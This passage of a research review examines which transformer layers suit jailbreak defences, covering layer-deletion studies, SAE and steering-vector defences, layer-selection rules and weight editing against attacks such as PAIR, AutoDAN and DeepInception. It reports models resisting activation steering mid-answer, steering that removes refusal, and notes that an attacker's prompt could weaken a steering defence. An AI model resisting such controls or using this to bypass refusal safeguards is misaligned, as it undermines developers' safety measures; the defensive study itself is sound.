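The evidence that middle layers tolerate change comes mainly from experiments that remove or reorder layers without retraining. Deleting layer l is an intervention in the same sense as applying a steering vector, because it adds −f(h(l)) to the residual stream, which cancels the layer's contribution.

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They checked how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on a million tokens of ordinary text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Changes to the layers in between did little damage, and did less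 in models with more layers.

An earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), similarly reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened next-token prediction.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered long runs of layers at once, mainly in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They tested the altered models on science questions, common sense, word prediction and school mathematics, and scaled the scores so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the unaltered model. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

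| What happened to the middle layers | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Ran side by side on the same input, with the averaged output fed back in, three times over | Slow decline |
| Ran one after another in random order | Slow decline |
| Ran in reverse order | Gradual decline |
| Ran side by side once, with their outputs averaged | Gradual decline, but steep in mathematics |
| Did not run at all | Gradual decline |
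| Gave way to copies of the single middle layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

A model with its middle layers in the wrong order does better than one with no middle layers, so each layer still contributes something useful when its input comes from an unfamiliar layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent information in a common format, although they do different things with it. Performance on mathematics and abstract reasoning fell most, presumably because one step depends on the result of another. A defender who tests only common-sense questions could therefore miss the largest drop in performance from disturbing the middle layers.

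#### How early is "early"?

These experiments support the idea that the middle is tolerant, but the fragile region they found is very close to the input. Lad and colleagues found severe damage only at the first layer. Sun and colleagues compared the stream at different depths and identified two "beginning" layers in Llama2-7B and three in the 40-layer Llama2-13B. They found that the number grows with model size, which suggests about three in a 42-layer model.

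In the SAE study, the earliest insertion in Gemma-2-9B was at layer 5, which by this count is already one of the tolerant middle layers. So is layer 3 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, if that model resembles Llama2-7B. The deletion experiments are therefore a good reason to avoid the first two or three layers, but little reason to prefer a layer halfway through the model to one an eighth of the way through.

That comparison applies results from some models to others, and the tested models are fairly old. Sun and colleagues report supporting results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, as well as for BERT, an older model with a different design. All of these came out before the Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3.1 models in the SAE study. Repeating the deletions on Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3.1 would take little compute, since it requires no training.

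#### A missing layer and a damaged stream

These experiments are limited evidence about the effect of an SAE. Deleting a layer leaves the earlier layers' contributions to the stream intact, whereas an SAE rebuilds the entire stream and can lose information from any layer up to that point. A model may therefore work well without layer 20's contribution but still do badly with a poor reconstruction of everything up to layer 20.

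Repeating the middle layer in the supposedly tolerant region harmed the model more than leaving out the layers there, so the middle layers clearly tolerate some changes much better than others. Perhaps repeating the same kind of update pushes the residual stream into a state that the last layers were never trained on.

Benchmarks can miss some of the damage even when whole layers are deleted. Sun and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which models with deleted layers became worse at answering factual questions and writing long responses, and retraining did not fully restore either ability.

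An SAE works as a defence only if it disrupts attacks more than it disrupts ordinary requests. If the later layers can tolerate an imperfect vector and still make good use of it, they may also be able to use one that carries an attack. This would be consistent with the SAE protecting Qwen much less in the middle of the model than at layer 7, though the SAE study offers no direct evidence for this explanation. An experiment on ordinary text can identify layers where a defence does little harm to ordinary performance, but it can't show that the defence is effective there.

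### Proposed stages of processing

Lad and colleagues suggest that models work in four overlapping stages, which would explain why the first and last layers are more fragile than the rest.

| Stage | Position | What the layers do | Effect of deleting a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe at the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle | Build up features of meaning from context | Small |
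| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | Small |
| Residual sharpening | End | Remove features that no longer help and settle the prediction | Large in some models |

Several measurements fit this account. Attention in the early layers goes mostly to the few preceding tokens, as a model would need to join the pieces of a word. Lad and colleagues also converted the stream after each layer directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. Over the first half of the model, these scores got hardly any closer to the final prediction. In the second half, the researchers found more neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens and, towards the end, more that lower it.

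The stages suggest why early damage might matter more. If a rebuilt vector at an early layer no longer encodes that two tokens form a name, the layers that build features about the named person lack that information. After the halfway point, most of those features already exist, and a similar loss might only make the choice of the next word less precise. So an early error could be harmful even if it never grew in length, because later layers need the information it removed.

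But the stages don't show that a defence belongs in the middle layers. The layers Saiyed and colleagues recommend for LLaMA fall on both sides of the proposed change from building features to making predictions. Layers a quarter of the way through the model are in the same feature-building stage as those just before halfway. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can run at the same time, and that individual tokens may follow a different course.

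### Correction by later layers

An early change also has more layers after it that could undo it. Lad and colleagues suspect that a transformer behaves partly like a group of shallower networks running in parallel, because the residual stream lets information bypass any layer. If one path fails, others can still reach the right prediction. They cite as evidence of these paths studies of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an earlier part.

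A model may still work without one of its layers because later layers compensate, because the deleted layer contributed little, or because other layers already contributed the same thing. In the last two cases, the rest of the model would not have to change what it does. A later layer compensates only if it writes something different because the earlier one is missing. The accuracy figures for deleted layers don't show which of these happened.

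If later layers do correct disturbances, inserting the defence early should harm ordinary performance less, because the model would have most of its layers left to recover from a poor copy of the stream. If each layer shrank an error by 5%, an error at layer 5 would have less than half the final effect of an equal error at layer 20.

The same process would weaken a defence that adds a steering vector towards refusal, because the vector is also a disturbance. Nothing guarantees that the later layers would remove its harmful side effects and preserve the refusal. The designer could make the vector longer to compensate, but that might cause more damage at the layers just after the insertion. An early steering vector could therefore be harmless but ineffective at small strengths and harmful at large ones.

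A defence based on an SAE is less exposed to this problem because later layers can't recover information that is missing from all the rebuilt vectors. They might reconstruct it from what remains, as a person can read a sentence with some letters missing, but that would be more likely for common words than for a precisely tuned adversarial suffix. This could improve ordinary answers while the attack still failed. It would also explain how an early SAE could give strong protection with only a modest loss of ordinary performance, although none of the studies above tested this.

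#### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

Some recoveries happen over many tokens instead of many layers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. They applied the steering at every generated token and adjusted its strength until first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

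In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering was still on, and the new answer included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. Four smaller models did so in under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures include only restarts that the model put into words, so they leave out any cases where it gradually returned to the subject without saying so.

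Much of the effect seems to come from the model reading its own text. When researchers gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B off-topic openings to continue, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The steered model, given similar openings, tried in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. The off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt self-correction without steering, and steering made recovery harder.

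The text of a restart does not fully explain why the steered model then stays on the subject. Compared with having no opening, a natural restart improved the model's focus on the subject 2.1 times as much as an on-topic opening of the same length supplied by the researchers. McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 SAE features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, so those features account for some of the restarts but not most.

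The study cannot show whether early steering provokes more resistance, because it used one steering layer per model. The only model that resisted often was the largest, and it was also steered earliest, at a relative depth of 0.42 compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for the others. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The choice of layer is another possible cause.

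Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the recovery rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%. The lower rate would be a small problem for a defender, but an attacker writes the prompt and could include such an instruction. It is uncertain how well this would work against a refusal vector, because McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant subjects, and a refusal is a relevant reply to a harmful request. They warn, however, that the same resistance could interfere with steering that developers use for safety.

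### Telling growth from correction

A fairly simple experiment could show which process dominates at each depth. Researchers would run a model on the same text three times:

1. In the first run, they leave the model alone and record what every layer writes.
2. In the second, they add d after layer l and let the later layers respond.
3. In the third, they add d again but force every later layer to write exactly what it wrote in the first run.

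In the third run, the final vector differs from the original by exactly d, so any difference in loss between the second and third runs comes from the later layers. If the loss is higher in the second run, those layers increased the damage, and if it is lower, they reduced it. Repeating this at each insertion layer, with d always the same share of the stream's length, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the error's size.

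The length of the final change can mislead by itself, because later layers might remove d and introduce a new error of about the same length. It helps to calculate how much of the original vector survives:

s = (Δ · d) / (d · d)

Δ is the total change in the final vector in the second run. If s is 1, d has reached the final vector at full strength, and if s is 0, the later layers have removed it. The part of Δ at right angles to d is whatever else the later layers changed in response. If d is an SAE's error, that part is likely to be mostly further damage. If d is a steering vector, that part may include the intended effect, because the model has to turn a push towards refusal into the words of a refusal at some point. A low value of s would therefore not prove that the steering had failed.

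The vectors should include random errors, real SAE errors and steering vectors, because the later layers may affect them differently. The researchers would also need to let the model write full answers, since a single pass can't show a recovery that begins several sentences later. SAE errors may well grow from the early layers while steering vectors fade, or the reverse. In that case, the best layer for one kind of defence would be a poor guide to the best layer for the other.

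## Steering vectors at different depths

Steering vectors allow a cleaner test of depth than SAEs do, because a researcher can compute one at every layer from the same examples with the same formula, then scale it to the length the comparison requires.

### Contrastive activation addition

The usual way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in a paper first posted in 2023. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it as follows:

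1. Take a set of questions, each with two opposite answers. For refusal, one answer declines a request and the other complies with it.
2. Run the model on each question with each answer in turn, and record the residual stream after layer l at the token that carries the answer. This gives two vectors per question, h⁺ with the behaviour and h⁻ without it.
3. Subtract one from the other and average over all N questions, so that v = (1/N) × the sum of (h⁺ − h⁻).
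4. Rescale v to a standard length for that layer, which is the average length of the vectors for all the behaviours under study.
5. While the model writes its reply, add the rescaled vector ṽ to the stream after layer l, multiplied by a coefficient α, so that x′ = x + α ṽ.

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. The refusal direction is also a difference between averages, but Arditi and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless instructions rather than from two answers to the same question.

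Subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, such as the question. Averaging then removes differences that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data in which every answer is "Yes" or "No". Each difference reflects both the behaviour and the change of word. "Yes" shows the behaviour in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, so the word difference cancels in the average. If "Yes" always showed the behaviour, the vector would partly push the model towards saying "Yes".

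Researchers have chosen the layer by trial and error since the method began. According to Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Rimsky and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models. They added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and kept the single layer with the largest effect on the model's answers. They found that large coefficients made the model's writing worse, so they limited the range of coefficients, but they still chose the layer by its effect on behaviour rather than by how little damage it caused.

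### Relative dose

A comparison across depths also has to account for the residual stream's typical length at each layer. A steering vector of length 10 is a 20% change at a layer where that length is 50, but a 5% change where it is 200. If the vector has more effect at the layer with the shorter stream, the reason could be the layer's depth or the fourfold difference in the vector's relative size. A 20% change at the other layer would require a vector of length 40.

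Raj defines relative dose as

η = |α| × m / r

where m is the length of the rescaled vector at that layer and r is the average length of the unsteered stream there. The coefficient α alone is a poor guide, because both m and r can change from layer to layer.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, measured the length of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B and found that it rises quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises steeply near the output. A vector of fixed length is therefore a small share of the stream in the last layers, so an experiment that used the same length at every layer could make late steering look ineffective only because the vector was too short.

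Equal relative doses may still disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers amplify some changes and shrink others. A designer could instead set the dose at each layer so that steering changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Raj used one such measure, KL divergence, to give random vectors the same side effects as the CAA vectors, rather than to match layers. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones hardly changed it, so the effect came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model.

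### The layers that changed behaviour most

Raj tested four chat models on seven behaviours:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- survival instinct
- preferring immediate rewards
- coordinating with other AI systems

The score was the probability that the model gave to whichever of the two answers showed the behaviour. The first stage of the search tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. The second took the nine layers around the best one, tried coefficients from −2 to 2, and selected the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

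| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | Relative depth | Layer for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.35 to 0.42 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 18 |

In each model, steering worked best in a narrow band of layers, and the best layer differed by only a few layers between behaviours. But the band was much deeper in Qwen2.5 than in the other three models. A designer who copied the relative depth of Llama's refusal layer, 0.42, would steer Qwen2.5 at layer 11, seven layers before its best layer.

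In the same Qwen model, SAEs protected far better at layer 7 than at layer 19, but steering had the most effect at layers 17 to 19. The best depth may therefore depend on the kind of intervention, even within one model. The steering result also suggests that layers 17 to 19 are not too late to influence the model, although Raj steered answers to multiple-choice questions and did not test jailbreaks.

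The search used the same coefficients at every layer without adjusting for the size of the residual stream. If a steering vector with a coefficient of 1 is larger relative to the stream in the middle layers, some of their advantage comes from stronger steering. The second stage reduces this problem by letting each layer use its best coefficient, but only for the nine layers that reached that stage.

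In another experiment, Raj did hold the relative dose constant, steering each behaviour at seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75 with a vector 20% as long as the stream. Raj then measured the effect on the other six behaviours. Steering towards sycophancy, for example, might also change how often the model refuses. These side effects averaged 3.6 percentage points at a depth of 0.42, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths.

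Depth therefore matters even at an equal dose, but the middle layers are not clearly better. In most of the Llama and Mistral cases, the side effects peaked at the depth where steering worked best. Vectors that have a strong effect at a layer may also change many other things, and a defender would want to know about these unintended changes before choosing that layer.

### The best layer depends on the measure

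The best layer to steer in a model can depend on the test. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Raj used, and selected a block of five neighbouring layers for each behaviour. For sycophancy they chose layers 6 to 10, whereas Raj chose layer 16.

The two studies used different examples and criteria. Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a finished conversation, asked whether the assistant in it had been sycophantic, and chose the layers where steering most changed the answer. This measures how the model judges a conversation, which may not match what it writes. Steering for deception changed the model's judgement of conversations from outside the training data, but hardly made its own replies more deceptive. A layer that scores well on such a test could therefore be a poor place for a defence.

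They also compared the best layers for steering with the best layers for detection:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |
| Recognising a high-stakes situation | 20 | 6 to 10 |

In two of the three cases, steering worked best about ten layers earlier than detection did. This is further evidence that the layer where a probe detects a behaviour most accurately is not necessarily the best layer to change. It may also be a problem for a defence that steers only when a probe detects something wrong, because the signal may be clearest after the best layer for steering has run. On a long reply, the defence could steer based on what the probe detected at the previous token, but it might miss the opening words.

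Strong steering damaged the text in both blocks. With the standard difference-of-averages vector for sycophancy on mathematics questions, a judge model's coherence rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from about 9 at a small coefficient to 1 at the strongest settings. Here a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour exactly onto the average example with it. Bajwa and Poesio applied this shift at all five layers of the block, so the total push was much larger than a coefficient of 1 would give at a single layer, which may explain some of the damage.

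### How much steering fits within a utility budget

After selecting the layers, Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss of capability within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He measured capability on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage). The result is a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest change in behaviour available within each limit.

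The test was deliberately strict. For each benchmark, Raj calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and the lower end of the worst interval had to stay within the budget:

min over benchmarks of (lower bound of the change in accuracy) ≥ −ε

where ε is the budget. A coefficient could fail because the loss might be too large, even if the measured loss was small. Raj then froze the chosen layer and coefficient and tested them on new questions. An intervention survived if the behaviour still clearly moved in the intended direction and all three benchmarks again passed.

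With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases at each budget.

| Budget | Cases where some steering fitted | Benchmarks passed on new questions | Behaviour and benchmarks both passed | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 44 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | not stated separately | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. The survival rate also excludes the 32 cases in which no steering fitted the budget. If those are included, a designer who allowed a loss of at most 1 point would have had a working intervention in 16% of cases, compared with 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5.

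Some of the failures at the 1-point budget probably reflect the size of the tests. If steering changed 60 answers out of 1,500, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same. But the lower end of the interval would be about 1.0 point below zero, so this harmless intervention would be on the border between passing and failing. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at this budget may be partly due to cautious statistics.

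#### Losses outside the budget

The budget limited losses only on the measure used to set it, and at the 3-point setting, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average. Most of the individual results are uncertain, because each used only 64 problems. The confidence interval showed a loss in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the other 42. The average is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than an average of 56 independent tests, because every case used the same 64 problems.

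The steered models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by an average of 6.63% on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It generally rose more at higher relative doses, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Relative dose is therefore worth reporting alongside the results, because it partly predicted damage that the protected benchmarks had not ruled out.

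#### Refusal in free text

The most discouraging result for a defender is that steering towards refusal did not make the models refuse more strongly. Raj had the models write full replies to 24 prompts on refusal, using the settings from the 3-point budget, and a judge model rated how strongly each reply refused on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 when steering away from refusal, and 2.51 when steering towards it.

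The vector had been selected for its effect on a choice between two answers, and that effect didn't carry over to written replies. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so self-correction, which occurred mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, is an unlikely explanation. Stronger steering can produce refusals, as Arditi and colleagues found when they added the refusal direction, but it might exceed the budget. With only 24 prompts, the test could also have missed a small improvement. Still, the result is no evidence that CAA is a useful defence at a 3-point loss.

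#### Why the frontier does not settle the choice of layer

Raj chose each layer solely for its effect on behaviour and measured capability afterwards, only at that layer. The results therefore show how much steering at the selected layers reduces capability, but not whether steering at other layers would reduce it more or less.

Suppose, for example, that steering at layer 13 raises the target behaviour by 20 points and lowers MMLU by 4, while steering at layer 9 raises the behaviour by 17 points and lowers MMLU by 1. If the MMLU loss may not exceed 1 point, Raj's procedure would select layer 13 and then weaken the vector until it met that limit, perhaps leaving a gain of only 5 points. Layer 9 would have been the better choice, but the procedure would already have discarded it.

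At the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 interventions survived in Qwen2.5, where Raj steered deepest, and 8 of 14 in Mistral. This is only weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the difference could easily be chance and the models differ in much more than the steering layer.

### Rules for choosing a layer

If the best layer changes with the model and the behaviour, a fixed middle layer is at best a starting point. Four papers from 2026 propose ways to choose a better layer.

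The most flexible rule is to choose a layer for each prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tried steering at every layer on several hundred training prompts per behaviour and recorded which layer worked best for each prompt. They then trained a small network to predict that layer from a numerical summary of the prompt. For a new prompt, the network makes this prediction before the model answers.

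Another approach is to choose the layer separately for each concept. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied the simplest form of steering, one vector applied at one layer. For each concept, they computed 500 difference vectors at every layer and measured how closely these pointed in the same direction at the last token of the prompt. They ranked the layers by this agreement and searched only the top 15 for the best layer and coefficient.

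Dang and Ngo choose which layers to steer by how the model separates harmful and harmless prompts. They use one direction for the whole model and measure how far each class's average activation lies along it at every layer. They steer only the layers where the two values have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two classes overlapped near zero in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers and separated less strongly in the late layers.

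This rule depends on where zero falls. A layer with class averages of 2 and −2 qualifies, but a layer with averages of 5 and 1 does not, even though the gap is 4 in both. The rule could therefore exclude a layer that separates the classes just as well.

Nguyen and colleagues score each layer using a tool from topology, the study of how shapes connect. They treat each pair's difference vector at that layer as a point, after rescaling its entries to make the layers comparable. The score is the total length of the shortest network of lines that joins all the points, so a high score means that the differences vary widely between examples. Nguyen and colleagues steer the model at the layers with the highest scores. They prove that this score can rank layers in the opposite order to class separation, but they do not prove that a higher score leads to better steering, which has to be tested by experiment.

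### What the rules gained

The four papers used different measures and different baselines, so their gains are not comparable with one another.

| Work | Main comparison | Result | Utility result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | The best single layer for each behaviour | Steerability up 19% in Llama 2 and 12% in Qwen1.5 | Fluency, repetition and coherence all above 4.5 out of 5 |
| Robertson and colleagues | A search over all layers | 39.8% fewer trials, with almost the same final score | A judged steering score, not accuracy on ordinary tasks |
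| Dang and Ngo | Steering at every layer | Success of 74.0% against 13.5% in one small model | Benchmark scores close to the unsteered model's |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Other selection rules, including random choice | Intended answer given 78.0% probability, against 76.6% for a random layer | Small changes in MMLU |

None of these main comparisons uses a middle layer fixed in advance as its baseline. Gadgil and colleagues come closest, but they used a stricter baseline, the best fixed layer found by searching. They use "steerability" to mean how steeply the model's preference for the intended answer rises as the coefficient increases. With CAA in Llama 2, choosing a layer for each prompt also raised the share of prompts steered in the right direction from 75% to 85%.

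Those gains were much smaller than they could have been. When Gadgil and colleagues used the best layer for each prompt, steerability was 55% higher than with a fixed layer in Llama 2 and 86% higher in Qwen1.5. These figures are upper limits, because choosing the best layer this way requires knowing the result in advance. The best layer varied between prompts, from early to late, and was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama 2 and 6.5 in Qwen1.5.

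Their safety test gave a similar result. With the best fixed layer, CAA made Llama 2 favour the safer of two replies on only 48% of prompts, and slightly reduced its preference for the safer reply on average. A defender using that layer would have pushed the model the wrong way about half the time. When the layer was chosen for each prompt, CAA made the model favour the safer reply on 56% of prompts.

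The rule by Robertson and colleagues mainly shortens the search for a layer. A search over all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to come within 5% of its best score, and a search restricted by the rule took 8.2. The final score changed by 0.16 on a scale of 100. The restriction noticeably hurt the result in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. They also found that some concepts are hard to steer at any layer, because the right direction changes from one question to the next and the average vector doesn't work well for any of them.

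#### Disagreement between the rules

Robertson and colleagues look for layers where the difference vectors agree, while Nguyen and colleagues look for layers where they are spread out. One version of the Nguyen rule scores layers only by how widely the vectors' directions vary, regardless of their lengths, which is close to the opposite of the Robertson rule. This version gave the best average result with one steered layer, at 79.2%.

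The two rules come from tests on different models, behaviours and measures, so both could be useful in those settings, but they cannot both describe a general property of good steering layers. The evidence for class separation is also mixed. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, choosing the single layer with the clearest separation gave an average of 76.5%, about the same as choosing a layer at random.

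The average for the second version also depends heavily on one model. The table gives the probability of the intended answer in each model, with steering at one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Widest spread, with length | Widest spread, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
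| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

In the two largest Qwen models, steering had little effect at the strength used, so the choice of layer made little difference. The layers might have differed more with a stronger vector.

#### Steering near the output

A result from Qwen2.5-3B is direct evidence that late steering can work. When three layers were steered for conscientiousness, a rule that included class separation selected layers 21 to 23, and the intended answer had a probability of 51.6%. The direction-only rule by Nguyen and colleagues selected layers 33 to 35, at the end of this 36-layer model, and the probability was 84.9%.

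This control may be less impressive than it seems. A fixed vector added so close to the output has little chance to interact with the question, so it mostly adds a similar amount to the score of "Yes" or "No" for every question. That would help a model that already distinguished the questions correctly but favoured one of the two words too strongly, and would help much less if the model had misjudged the question. Comparing the gain on questions where the intended answer was "Yes" with the gain on those where it was "No" would help to separate these possibilities.

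#### Selective steering and ordinary performance

Dang and Ngo report the clearest utility benefit from steering only at selected layers. They steered models away from refusing harmful requests, so success in their experiments means control over the behaviour, not a safer model. In Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier method that rotated the vectors at every layer reduced the GSM8K score from 88% to zero, while rotating only at the selected layers left it at 88%.

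However, the two methods differ in more than their choice of layers, because the earlier one also distorted the length of the vectors and the new one keeps it constant. Dang and Ngo report that removing either improvement made the results much worse. Acting at every layer is not always destructive. In their baselines, erasing the refusal direction throughout Gemma-2-9B left its benchmark scores almost unchanged, though it also changed the behaviour much less. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so chance could hide a loss of several points.

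The large gain in control also came from a small model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, selective steering succeeded 74.0% of the time, against 13.5% for the earlier rotation method and 39.4% for an improved version of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, selective steering and the improved rotation method both succeeded 87.5% of the time, and the earlier method 86.5%, so selecting layers made almost no difference to control.

#### Testing layers instead of predicting them

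A designer can also choose layers by testing them instead of using geometry. Nguyen and colleagues compared their geometric rule with a method that learns from such tests which layers to steer for each prompt. Averaged over one to three steered layers, the learned method reached 81.3% and the rule 78.9%. Testing took 15.9 minutes for all six behaviours, compared with 8.4 minutes for the rule, and led to slightly higher perplexity.

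A few extra minutes are worthwhile for a defence that will run on every request. The same sweep could also test several coefficients at each layer on harmless requests and a benchmark such as GSM8K, so that the designer could discard layers where steering works but harms ordinary performance too much.

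## Defences trained or edited into chosen layers

Defenders can also train a model to resist attacks while still answering ordinary requests well, by adjusting the weights of chosen layers or of a small module added at one layer. This training can account for how later layers will respond to the change, which the methods for producing a sparse autoencoder or a difference-of-averages vector do not. The best layer for a learned defence may therefore differ from the best layer for those methods.

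The depth of a learned defence can mean either the layers it changes or the layer at which training measures the result. The designer chooses these separately, so a method can change the weights of layer 4 to correct the output of layer 30.

### Editing early, middle and late layers

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) first looked for the layers that refusal depends on. They gave four models 100 harmful requests, removed runs of consecutive layers, and recorded which removals led to a harmful answer. The layers that appeared most often in those removals, which they call safety layers, were mostly early. In their examples, removing layers 3 to 5 was enough to make Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B comply.

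The counting method does not explain this result. More runs include middle layers than layers near the ends, so the count would favour the middle if every layer mattered equally. But removal is a crude test, because it can make a model look safe by breaking it. When the researchers asked Llama-2-7B for a racist joke, it complied with layers 3 to 5 removed but produced only a muddled sentence with layers 3 to 6 removed.

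A layer that refusal depends on is also not necessarily the best one to strengthen. To test that, Zhao and colleagues edited the weights with a method they call LED:

1. They chose the layers to edit, usually the safety layers and a few others.
2. They converted the residual stream after each late layer into word scores and divided the score of a refusal word by the highest score of any word. Layers where this ratio averaged below 0.5 on jailbreak prompts became the targets.
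3. They changed the weights of the edited layers so that the vectors at the target layers led to a safe reply, by minimising −log P(safe reply | harmful request).

LED's targets were layers 29 to 31, the last three. In a 7B Llama model, the ratio stayed at 1 for plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks lowered it to between 0.4 and 0.6 at layers 26 to 30 and below 0.2 at the last layer. LED therefore changes weights in much earlier layers to correct an effect that is most visible near the output.

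The table shows the results of editing different layers of Mistral-7B. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over four attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN (a search that produces readable prompts), GPTFuzzer (which varies handwritten templates) and DeepInception (which hides the request inside nested fiction). MT-Bench measures utility by having a judge model rate replies to 80 two-part questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

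| Edited layers | Relative depth | Mean ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 0.42 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 0.84 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 0.06 to 0.19 and 0.42 to 0.48 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 0.06 to 0.19 and 0.84 to 0.90 | 24% | 6.78 |

The single-layer results fit the claim by Saiyed and colleagues better than their own data do. The early layer (layer 4) protected best, and the late layer hardly protected at all. The middle layer (layer 13) protected nearly as well as the early one, trailing it by 2 to 7 points across the four attacks, with a smaller loss of utility. The difference in utility is less certain, because 0.19 points on an 80-question test could easily be chance.

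The best choice depends on how far the MT-Bench score may fall. Layer 13 is best if the limit is 0.15 points, the combination of early and middle layers if it is 0.2, and the eight early layers if it is 0.7. Layer 4 alone is never the best choice, because the combination has both a lower ASR and a higher MT-Bench score.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss from editing only early layers to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That is plausible, but the comparison includes no test, such as XSTest, of how often the model refuses those harmless requests. It also covers only one model and three single-layer edits, one each at an early, middle and late layer.

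The same layers can be much less useful with another training method. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on the same data, its mean ASR over five attacks was 48% with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, and 11% with LED. Restricting LoRA to the safety layers clearly improved protection against only one attack. The researchers suggest that LED does better because it corrects several late layers, whereas LoRA trains only on the final output.

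#### A defence confined to the last layers

A later method put the whole edit near the output. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, measured how much probability each layer gave to agreeable openings such as "sure" when the model read a harmful request. This probability was highest in layers near the output. They trained the layer with the highest probability to produce harmful answers, used those answers as examples of what to unlearn, and then trained that layer and its neighbours against them. A further penalty kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the originals. They edited layers 29 and 30 of Mistral-7B and layers 30 and 31 of Llama-2-7B.

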